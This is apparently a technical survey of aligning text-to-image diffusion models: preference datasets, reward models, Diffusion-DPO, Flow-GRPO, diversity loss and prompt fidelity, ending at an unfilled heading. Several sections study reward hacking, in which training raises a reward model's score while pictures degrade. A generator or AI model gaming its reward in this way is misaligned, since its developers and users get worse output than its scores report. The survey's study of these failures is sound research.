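# Aligning image generators with human intent: preferences, facts, personalisation, harm avoidance and watermarking

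## How image generators work and where they can be steered

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen, OpenAI's DALL-E series and Midjourney made the technique widely known. Developers train a neural network on a very large collection of captioned pictures, many of them from the internet, until it can produce new pictures of the same kind. This training alone does not ensure that the model shows everything a prompt mentions, gets facts right, or refuses to produce an abusive picture of a real person.

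Work on that gap is usually called alignment. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), starts from the observation that the training objective does not necessarily match human intentions, so a picture can be technically plausible and still leave out parts of a complicated description. Nearly every remedy acts on one of the few steps between prompt and picture.

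### From prompt to picture

Most of the systems above are diffusion models: generators that start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on correcting such models while they run, describes the sequence roughly like this:

1. A text encoder, a language network such as CLIP or T5, converts the prompt into a list of vectors.
2. The program draws the starting noise, an array of random numbers from a normal distribution.
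3. A denoising network estimates the noise in the array, a sampling rule removes some of it, and the two repeat this for a set number of steps.
4. A decoder converts the cleaned array into pixels.

The array in steps 2 and 3 is usually a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, because working on the pixels directly takes much more computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU days to train, and that producing 50,000 samples took about five days on a single A100 processor. Much of that computation went into detail too fine for anyone to notice. They first trained an encoder to compress pictures and a decoder to restore them with little visible loss, then did all the denoising on the compressed version. A picture 512 pixels square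 with three colour values per pixel holds 786,432 numbers. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position, the latent holds 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer.

The prompt enters the denoising network through layers of cross-attention. The network computes a query vector Q for every position in the latent, and a key K and a value V for every token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word). It combines them as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the query vectors. Each position thus receives a weighted mixture of the token values, with the most weight on tokens whose keys best match its query. These weights determine which words influence which regions of the picture, as *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, explains. In an example from *A-STAR*, the weights for "cat" and "bird" are high where the cat and the bird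 appear, which makes them useful to adjust when the generator leaves out one of the animals.

### What training rewards

To train the denoising network, developers take a picture from the collection, encode it as a latent z, draw random noise ε, and mix the two at a randomly chosen noise level t:

z_t = α_t·z + σ_t·ε

Here α_t and σ_t set the proportions. The network ε_θ receives the mixture, the noise level and the encoded caption c, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that guess:

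L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

The network learns to predict all the noise in the mixture, not just the noise added in one step, as *Generative Models* (2026), a technical introduction, states explicitly. For example, suppose one coordinate has a clean value of 1.0 and noise of −0.5. With α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the mixture is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. If the network predicts −0.3 for the noise, the squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

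Generation uses the same arithmetic without a known answer. From the mixture 0.5 and the noise guess −0.3, the sampling rule infers a clean value of (0.5 + 0.18)/0.8 = 0.85. At high noise levels, the inferred picture is a blurry average of many possible ones, so the rule mixes the 0.85 with the guessed noise again at a lower noise level, say α = 0.96 and σ = 0.28. This gives 0.732, and the network makes a new guess from that.

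The loss is calculated from a training picture, its caption and some random noise, with no term for whether anyone likes the result, whether the scene is true, or whether the picture could hurt somebody. The network's guess has the lowest expected error when it equals the average of the noise over all the training pictures that could lie behind the given mixture and caption. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) states the equivalent result that the network learns the direction in which noisy data become more probable. So the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the distribution of the training data. If nine in ten training pictures with the caption "a doctor" show a man, a model that generates men nine times in ten has a lower loss than one that generates equal numbers of men and women, whatever its developer would prefer.

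Reweighting the loss shifts the emphasis of training between fine and coarse structure, but the network's output is still judged against the training picture. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which introduced the simple squared-error form, drops the weights that an exact derivation would give, so lightly noised examples count for less and training focuses on harder cases.

The model learns to follow prompts through the same process, but only as far as the captions describe the pictures. If captions read "a dog in a park" and leave out the three red balls on the grass, the model gets little training in counting balls. The loss also doesn't penalise copying. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to these models, traces privacy leaks to their tendency to memorise details of training pictures and reproduce them later.

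Two other families of generator, flow-matching and autoregressive models, share the limitation that their basic training target comes from existing pictures. A flow-matching model learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which each point should move along a path from noise to image, and generates a picture by solving a differential equation to follow that path. In the technical history *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) credits these models with stable training and good pictures in fewer steps. An autoregressive model treats the picture as a sequence of pixels or image tokens and predicts each one from those before it, much as a language model predicts text. Its training is stable, but generating one element after another can be slow. It has no starting noise to adjust because randomness enters at each token.

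### Guidance

Plain denoising often ties a picture to its prompt too weakly, and developers strengthen the tie with guidance. An earlier method used a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to push each step towards the desired label. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. During training they replace the caption with an empty one at random (Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give 10% of the time as typical), so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. At each generation step the program computes both predictions and combines them:

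e = e_u + w(e_c − e_u)

Here e_u is the unconditional prediction, e_c the prediction given the prompt, and w the guidance weight. For a coordinate with e_u = 0.2 and e_c = 0.5, the prompt shifts the prediction by 0.3. Guidance with w = 7.5 scales that shift to 2.25, so the result is 2.45, far above both predictions. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with w = 1 the result is the conditional prediction.

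The form above appears in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), among other places. Ho and Salimans originally wrote it as (1 + w)e_c − w·e_u. In their notation the same setting has a weight of 6.5, and the result is again 7.5 × 0.5 − 6.5 × 0.2 = 2.45.

The idea behind the formula is to multiply each picture's probability by the probability that a recogniser would assign the prompt to it, raised to the power w. If the recogniser would assign the prompt to one picture with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.6, the first gains a factor of 1.5 over the second at w = 1 and about 21 at w = 7.5. Raising w therefore favours typical, unmistakable examples and reduces variety. Ho and Salimans present this as a trade-off between the quality of single samples and the diversity of the set, which they control by changing the weight.

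The reweighting only motivates guidance, though. Lai and colleagues show that a guided sampler does not, in general, draw from the reweighted distribution, even with perfect predictions. They also point to a more practical limit, that people can dislike a sample even when it satisfies the prompt. Guidance amplifies whatever the network has learned to associate with the prompt's words, including the nine male doctors.

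### Where a developer can intervene

There are six places to act, and developers use all of them.

| Point | What the developer changes | One aim pursued there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which pictures and captions the model learns from | Prompt fidelity: fuller captions tie more words to what they depict |
| Weights | The finished model, by further training (fine-tuning) | Personalisation: a few photographs teach the model one particular dog |
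| Starting noise | The random array from which generation begins | Human preference: try several arrays and keep the best-scoring picture |
| Generation steps | The prediction or the attention weights at each step | Harm avoidance: push the picture away from nudity or gore |
| Finished image | The pixels after decoding | Marking: add a hidden signal that a detector can read |
| Surrounding product | What happens to the prompt before generation and to the picture afterwards | Factual correctness: look up a named building before drawing it |

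The pairings in the table are examples, and most aims can be pursued at several points. Developers can also adjust a model's weights to match human preferences. Liu and colleagues report that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 fine-tuned its large base models on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. Watermarks can be added during generation. *Luminark* (2026) uses guidance to make patches of the picture lighter or darker according to a secret pattern. For harmful content, Wei and colleagues describe prompt filters and safety checkers, which don't change the model's parameters, and concept negation, which restricts what the model can output.

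Steering a generator while it makes a picture can weaken the match between harmless prompts and their pictures, by an amount that varies between models. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) derives a "safety direction" from a language model and applies it inside image generators at an adjustable strength. This reduced the rate of unsafe pictures on a standard set of risky prompts across the models tested. Raising the strength did little harm to the match in Flux1-Schnell, but the match declined faster in Z-Image when safety gains were strong, so a strength chosen for one generator may not suit another.

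The six points also differ in who can undo them. A prompt filter affects only people who use the product. Wei and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the finished images from attackers with full access to the weights and code, and observe that the second case is common in the open-source community. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filter, set the guidance weight and pick the starting noise. The effects of changes to the data or the weights remain in the downloaded model, although the user can fine-tune it again.

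### Whose intent

"Human intent" suggests one human. Imagine that someone types a request for a named politician under arrest, in the manner of a living illustrator, and plans to post the result. At least six parties have a stake in what happens next:

- The user wants the picture as described, and quickly.
- The developer wants satisfied customers, and also no scandal or lawsuit.
- The person depicted never took part in the exchange and probably wants no such picture to exist.
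- The artist imitated may object to the use of their work in training, to the imitation, or to both.
- The later viewer, who sees the post without the prompt, wants to know whether the arrest happened.
- The public authority decides which pictures are unlawful and may require a label on the rest.

Only the user appears in the guidance formula, through the prompt. None of the six appears directly in the training loss, which is computed from the pictures and captions of whoever happened to make and post them. Preference training adds another group, the annotators who compare pictures for the developer, as a stand-in for users in general. They are an unreliable stand-in even before the other parties are considered, since Liu and colleagues list the diversity of human preferences, their change over time and their frequent conflicts among the field's open problems. Better prompt-following gives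 the user in this example more of what they want and the politician less, but improving the model's skill doesn't settle which of them should prevail.

### How surveys draw the boundary

Published surveys disagree about how much of this belongs under alignment. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) has a narrow scope. It covers techniques that optimise a model on human preferences, with applications that extend to medical imaging, robotics and autonomous driving. Liu and colleagues write more broadly of intentions and expectations, and mention harmful content as a symptom of misalignment, but they too largely review preference-learning methods. By their count of Google Scholar entries in July 2025, only 2.0% of alignment studies concerned diffusion models, against 98.0% for language models. The 2.0% figure probably understates the work on image generators,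 because much research on safety, privacy or watermarking is not labelled as alignment.

A still narrower term, common in technical papers, is "text–image alignment", which means only that the picture matches the prompt. Matching the prompt overlaps with human preference. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) finds that models better at telling matching captions from mismatched ones also do better on human preference scores. It illustrates this with pairs of high-quality pictures in which annotators chose the one closer to the prompt, such as one with two portals instead of one. The paper claims only that part of human preference comes from a better match, which seems right, since two pictures can both contain two portals and differ a good deal in appeal.

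Other surveys group the wider aims under trust or responsibility. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort 98 papers by robustness, fairness, security, privacy, factuality and explainability. Wei and colleagues use privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness. The lists are similar, but the categories differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues define factuality as agreement with facts or common sense, rather than just a match with the prompt. Wei and colleagues define truthfulness as accuracy to both established facts and specific instructions, so the missing portal is a failure of truthfulness in their scheme but not of factuality in Zhang and colleagues'. Surveys also classify watermarking differently. Shirvani puts it with deepfake detection under responsible deployment, while *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based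 Model* (2026) puts it under "trustworthy generation", alongside hidden backdoors and the protection of pictures against unauthorised training.

Some work ignores the division. *DETONATE* (2025), a benchmark paper, defines alignment as capturing user intent while maintaining safety and fairness. It supplies about 100,000 pairs of chosen and rejected pictures, generated from prompts in hate-speech datasets and covering race, gender and disability. It trains image generators on these pairs with a variant of the method that others use to make pictures more appealing. The two uses differ mainly in the rule for deciding which picture in each pair is better.

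## Training image models on human preferences

Guidance makes a picture match its prompt more closely, but the picture can still look bad. To correct that, developers collect people's choices between pictures and train a network, called the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the generator to produce pictures that the reward model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes from work on language models.

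### Collecting comparisons

An annotator sees a prompt with two pictures generated from it and picks the better one. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports 137,000 compared pairs in ImageRewardDB, 584,000 in Pick-a-Pic and 798,000 in HPDv2, all released in 2023. The paper's dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million pairs drawn from 1.08 million pictures. It adds high-quality photographs and the output of newer generators, because earlier scoring models learned mainly from pictures made by Stable Diffusion and its variants.

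People often disagree about which of two images is better. Average agreement among annotators was 59.9% for HPDv2, and Ma and colleagues report 76.5% for HPDv3. Their annotators had to match the verdict of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%. These steps make the labels cleaner but remove the pairs on which people differ, so the reward model learns the taste of annotators who agree with one another and with the artists.

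### Fitting the reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The network gives each picture x a score r(x, c) for the prompt c. The probability that a person prefers picture x_w to picture x_l is then

P(x_w beats x_l | c) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. If the preferred picture scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. A score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt does not change it.

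The 2023 scorers combined this formula with networks that relate pictures to text. ImageReward used BLIP, while PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) used CLIP. HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input). To allow for annotators' mistakes, HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each score. The bigger network accounts for most of the improvement. In tests by Ma and colleagues, accuracy on HPDv3 pairs was 63.5% with CLIP and 76.3% with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, and the spread added another 0.6 points.

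The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each scorer picked the same picture as the human annotators, as Ma and colleagues measured it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Scorer | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPDv2 pairs | HPDv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
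| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The accuracy of both PickScore and HPSv2 drops to about 65% on the newer pictures in HPDv3. HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3, so its 76.9% there may well overstate how accurate it will be on pictures from later generators. Scorers are better at ranking generators than at ranking individual pictures. Ranking 11 generators by their average HPSv3 score gave a rank correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, presumably because errors on single pictures partly cancel in an average. Training a generator relies on the scores of single pictures, where these errors don't cancel.

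A scorer can also predict people's preferences without recognising what is in the picture. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that none of its baseline models trained on human preferences did well at both preference prediction and visual reasoning.

Some developers skip the special training and ask a general vision-language model which of two pictures is better. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* tests such judges on four tasks, including text-to-image generation, with 1,000 expert-annotated pairs for each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, agreed with the experts 66–75% of the time, compared with 59% for the older GPT-4o and more than 90% for humans. The benchmark includes only pairs on which experts strongly agreed, which raises the human figure. In text-to-image generation, the models did worst on prompts from WISE, a benchmark of world knowledge,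 with 47–66% agreement according to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026).

*GenArena* (2026) reports that the same models agree with people more often when they compare two pictures than when they score each one separately. The order of the pictures can bias the answer, so *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows its judge each pair in both orders. Other automatic rewards measure only how well the picture matches the prompt, using questions about the picture or, in *PromptEcho* (2026), a vision-language model's prediction loss, without any human labels.

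### The distribution that training aims for

A generator that simply maximised the score would end up making, for each prompt, whichever picture scores highest, even if that picture owed its score to an error in the reward model. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the generator as it was before alignment training:

J(p) = E_p[r(x, c)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the average of log(p/p_ref) over pictures drawn from p. It is zero when p and p_ref are identical, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, derive the same objective from a fixed limit on the divergence.

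To find the best p, suppose that there are finitely many possible pictures, whose probabilities must add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x|c) to zero gives

r(x, c) − β·log(p(x|c)/p_ref(x|c)) − β − λ = 0

where λ is the multiplier for the constraint. Neither β nor λ depends on the picture, so solving for p gives

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c)·exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

with Z(c) as the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

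Suppose three possible pictures have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.500, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. Dividing each weight by the sum, 2.793, gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.5, the exponents double and the probabilities become about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

The aim itself therefore causes some loss of variety. At β = 0.5, the average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.76, and the picture the original model made half the time nearly disappears. The formula amplifies errors in the reward in the same way. If one of the third picture's two points comes from an error in the reward model, that error multiplies the picture's weight by e², or about 7.4. A picture with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, so this kind of training can only reweight what the generator could already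 produce.

Z(c) is a sum over all possible images, which nobody can compute, so developers approach p* indirectly. Some drop the penalty and rely on small updates or early stopping to keep the model near its starting point.

### Backpropagating the reward

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate the gradient of its score with respect to each pixel. The chain rule carries that gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, and the methods differ mainly in which steps they train. ReFL trains one random step, DRaFT the last few, and Deep Reward Supervision a sparse subset, according to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026).

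The gradient gives the exact direction that raises the score, even when the increase comes from exploiting the reward model's faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier observations that DRaFT sometimes reduced diversity and produced visual patterns peculiar to the reward. It also cites a hypothesis, without proof, that direct access to gradients makes a method more prone to such exploitation. A more basic limit is that some rewards, such as a person's vote, have no gradient.

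### Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for p* for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β·log(p*(x|c)/p_ref(x|c)) + β·log Z(c)

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(c) cancels. The generator's own probabilities can then replace the rewards, and the generator can train directly on the annotators' choices.

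A diffusion model doesn't readily give the probability of a finished picture, though. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with the denoising error, because a low error over all noise levels goes with a high probability. The program adds noise to both pictures of a pair, and the current model and a frozen copy of the reference model each predict that noise. Call the current model's squared errors e_w on the preferred picture and e_l on the rejected one, and mark the reference model's errors with "ref". The loss is

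L = −log σ(−B·[(e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref)])

where B combines β with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both reference errors are 0.10 and B is 50. If training lowers the error on the preferred picture to 0.08 and raises the error on the rejected one to 0.11, the bracket is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03. The loss falls to −log σ(1.5) = 0.20.

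But the loss can also fall while the model gets worse at both pictures. If the errors rise to 0.11 on the preferred picture and 0.16 on the rejected one, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05 and the loss is only 0.08. A falling loss is weak evidence that the generator's pictures are improving, so developers have to look at them.

McAllister and colleagues describe the method as simple to implement but limited to cases with annotated preference pairs. Those pairs are also fixed before training starts, so as the generator changes, they become less informative about its current mistakes.

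### From DDPO to Flow-GRPO

Policy-gradient methods need only a score for each finished picture, and the score can come from any source. DDPO, one such method, treats generation as a sequence of random choices. At each step, the network outputs a mean for the next, slightly cleaner array, and the sampler draws a value around that mean. After a batch of pictures is generated and scored, training moves each mean towards the value the sampler drew if the picture scored better than average, and away from it otherwise.

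For example, suppose one coordinate has a mean of 0.50, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sampler drew 0.58 for a picture that scored well. Moving the mean to 0.52 makes that draw exp((0.08² − 0.06²)/(2 × 0.1²)) = 1.15 times as probable. The training objective multiplies this ratio by the picture's advantage, a measure of how much better it scored than the others. It also clips the ratio, say at 1.1, so raising the draw's probability beyond that limit doesn't increase the objective.

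Flow-matching models normally follow a deterministic path, so the sampler makes no random choices along the way that training could reinforce. Flow-GRPO adds them. Sun and colleagues give its modified equation as

dx = [v + (σ_t²/2t)(x + (1 − t)v)]dt + σ_t·dw

where v is the velocity, σ_t the amount of added noise and dw a random increment. The extra term in the brackets compensates for the noise, so that the distribution of arrays at each noise level stays the same in theory. With σ_t = 0 the original path returns.

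The "GRPO" in Flow-GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, a method from language-model training. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and each picture's score is compared with those of the rest of its group. This removes the need for a second network that predicts the average score. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, reports that Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of composition, from 63% to 95% and accuracy in drawing written characters from 59% to 92%. Software can check both tasks fairly directly, but it has no such check for general preference.

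### Group normalisation and reward hacking

Flow-GRPO calculates the advantage of picture i from the rewards in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation)

Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages of groups with almost no real differences. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2236, so their advantages are −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 have a mean of 0.515 and a standard deviation of 0.01118, and their advantages are the same. Sun and colleagues make this point with CLIP scores and show that the expected advantage contains a factor of one over the standard deviation.

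Suppose the reward model overrates the lowest-scoring picture by 0.04. The order stays the same in the wide group, but in the narrow group the worst picture becomes the best, and the update in its favour is as strong as one based on a large and genuine difference. Random errors would average out over many prompts, but reward models have systematic biases. A reward model that slightly favours saturated colours will give the most saturated of four equally good pictures the highest advantage, prompt after prompt. Training then raises the reward model's score without making the pictures better by human judgement, which is called reward hacking.

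Pref-GRPO addresses the problem by comparing the pictures in a group in pairs, instead of scoring each one, and rewarding each picture with the share of comparisons it wins. Sun and colleagues describe this as a change from maximising scores to fitting preferences. Tiny gaps between scores no longer affect the reward, but the benefit depends on the judge. If the judge ranks four near-identical pictures in a consistent order, they win 0, 1/3, 2/3 and all of their comparisons. After normalisation, those shares again become −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. The method therefore helps only if comparisons are more reliable than differences between scores, and the results in *GenArena* suggest that they often are.

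Sun and colleagues change the advantage formula instead. Their method, Super-Linear Advantage Shaping, takes each reward's difference from the group mean, raises its magnitude to the power 1 + γ and keeps the sign. It then divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts. With γ = 1, the best picture in the wide group gets 0.3² = 0.09 before the division, and the best picture in the narrow group gets 0.015² = 0.000225, or 1/400 as much. On the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Dev, the method scored 0.67 on GenEval, while DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO, scored 0.54 with the same rewards and settings. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were closer, at 0.53 for Super-Linear Advantage Shaping and 0.51 for DanceGRPO.

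McAllister and colleagues point to another weakness of training on a reward, even with a well-scaled advantage. Any trait that doesn't affect the score can drift, whereas in ordinary training the pictures in the dataset constrain every trait. A generator trained for legible lettering may therefore get worse at everything else. Flow-GRPO speeds up the drift because it reinforces whole random steps, and most of each step has nothing to do with the score.

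Their alternative generates two pictures from the same starting noise, with small random variations along the way. It then pushes the velocity on both paths toward the better picture, in proportion to the difference in reward. They report faster convergence, higher rewards and fewer artifacts than Flow-GRPO, which began to introduce artifacts during long training runs.

### What reward hacking looks like

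Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, on one reward at a time and tracked other measures. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. The colours became vivid and then unrealistic, and the measures collapsed shortly after 1,200 training steps. With an object detector as the reward, the model produced simpler scenes centred on the named objects, and the aesthetic and preference scores fell.

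Whichever reward was used in training, some pictures had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove these faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely above chance. Counting ties as half, ImageReward reached 68% and UnifiedReward, a more recent scorer based on a vision-language model, 65%. A predictor of aesthetic appeal reached only 42%, which means it gave the higher score to the defective picture more often than to the clean one.

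Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. They used an automatic procedure to refine the question's wording on about 200 example pictures and left the model's weights unchanged. ArtifactReward picked the clean picture in 80% of the pairs, although the same team designed the test.

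Adding it to HPS during training raised the realism score on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 and the overall score from 0.359 to 0.380, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The original Janus-Pro scored 0.36 for realism and 0.278 overall, so training on HPS alone still improved both scores. The hacking reduced the benefits of training but did not cancel them.

A biased scorer can make images worse even when the generator isn't trained on its scores. Ma and colleagues generated pictures over several rounds, each time using a scorer to pick the best one, then adding noise to it and generating again from the result. With PickScore, one of several scorers they tried, the final pictures were oversaturated and departed from their prompts.

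### Loss of variety

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied how preference training affects diversity. They trained FLUX.dev with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, then generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. They measured diversity by the distances between pictures in the feature space of DINO, an image-recognition network. The average PickScore rose from 0.226 to 0.243, while diversity fell from 0.70 to 0.54. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures, fell from 5.14 to 2.82. After training, portrait prompts repeatedly produced much the same person.

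Tan and colleagues' explanation fits the three-picture example. Each round of training moves the model towards its previous distribution multiplied by the exponential of the advantages. If the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 replaced the advantages in every round, two full rounds at β = 1 would give the same result as one at β = 0.5: 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. A third round would raise the last picture's probability to about 0.93. Unless something ties the model to the original reference, the effective β keeps shrinking. Limited sampling makes this worse, because a kind of picture that never appears in a group can't receive any credit.

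Researchers who train language models often counter such narrowing by rewarding entropy, the randomness of the model's choices. Tan and colleagues show that the direct equivalent has no effect in a flow model, because at each step the sampler draws from a normal distribution whose width is set by a fixed noise schedule. Training moves only the mean, so the entropy of each step stays the same even as the finished pictures grow more alike.

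Two proposed methods, Perc-EC and Perc-VC, measure the spread in a space that reflects visible differences. They decode each intermediate array into pixels, pass the result through an image encoder, and measure how far the encoder's output lies from the point that the earlier version of the model predicted. Perc-EC adds this spread to the reward with a weight λ. Perc-VC instead penalises a mismatch between the spread in the encoder's space and the spread in the latent. The table shows results with PickScore's own encoder.

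| Training of FLUX.dev | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.61 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 0.61 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 |

The KL penalty recovered less than half of the lost diversity and removed more than half of the gain in PickScore. Perc-VC was as diverse as the penalised model and scored higher than plain Flow-GRPO. Perc-EC produced more varied pictures than the original model but lost about half the gain in PickScore. Training with this encoder took about 1% longer per iteration.

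The DINO column is a useful check because DINO was not used in the training that produced these rows. But distances between features are only a proxy for variety, because a generator could score well by repeating the same face with different backgrounds and lighting.

### An industrial example

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a production model this way. For text-to-image generation, the team used three reward models, one each for prompt match, aesthetic quality and portraits. Each is a vision-language model that rates a single picture from 1 to 5. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each rating. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for a 5, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 3 give a reward of 3.9.

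Xu and colleagues chose ratings over Bradley-Terry comparisons after training a generator with each kind of reward model and finding better texture and fewer artifacts with ratings. They suggest that a rating conveys how good a picture is, not only whether it is better than another. This need not contradict *GenArena*, because agreement with people's choices and usefulness as a training signal are separate things. The evidence from Qwen is fairly thin, since it consists of sample pictures and the annotators followed different instructions for ratings and comparisons.

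Several of their choices deal with reward hacking. Generation takes 40 steps, and training on all of them led to hacking that visibly degraded the images within a few iterations. They trained on only a subset, mostly the early, high-noise steps that settle the image's layout. They also dropped every prompt whose group of images received similar rewards, which removed many of the groups where normalisation would have inflated small differences.

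Xu and colleagues settled on using guidance during generation but not in the training objective. When they used it in both, the images eventually became incoherent. With no guidance in either, the rewards rose steadily, but the model lost its ability to reproduce styles and draw well-known celebrities.

They trained a separate model for image editing because tuning a model for one task could make it worse at the other. They then merged the two into a student model, which generated its own images and learned to match the velocity predicted by the appropriate teacher at each step.

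On Qwen-Image-Bench, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100, with the largest gain, 6.72 points, in creative generation. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led the same table with 64.69. The scores come from a judge model trained on ratings by 80 professional artists, so the gains could reflect preferences it shares with the learned scorer used in training. But the image model also improved in a public arena where users vote between anonymous pictures. Its Elo rating there rose from 1115 to 1193, which by the standard Elo formula means winning about 61% of direct comparisons with the earlier version.

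The portrait reward is based on a very specific kind of human preference. Annotators rated facial attractiveness and the realism of skin and hair, and Xu and colleagues say the reward captures standards of human beauty that a general aesthetic score would miss. Every user who asks for a picture of a person therefore gets a face shaped partly by those annotators' idea of good looks.

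## Making the image match the prompt

An image can please annotators and still leave out part of what the user asked for. Researchers therefore test and improve prompt fidelity (how fully an image matches its prompt) separately from annotator preference. Given "two red cats to the left of a blue box", a generator may draw three cats, omit the box, put the cats on the right, or draw blue cats beside a red box. If the user adds "and no dog", the generator may draw a dog anyway. If the user asks for a word on the side of the box, the letters may be garbled.

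Some of these faults have nearly disappeared, but others persist. *TIFA* (2023) found that generators handled common objects, animals and colours well but struggled with several objects at once, with spatial relations and with giving each figure the right activity. In *GenEval 2* (2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues had people check newer models and found much the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but got their relative positions right only 60% of the time. Counting and verbs such as "chasing" were also weak spots, and many of the wrong attributes were ones the prompt had given to another object.

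### Where the failures come from

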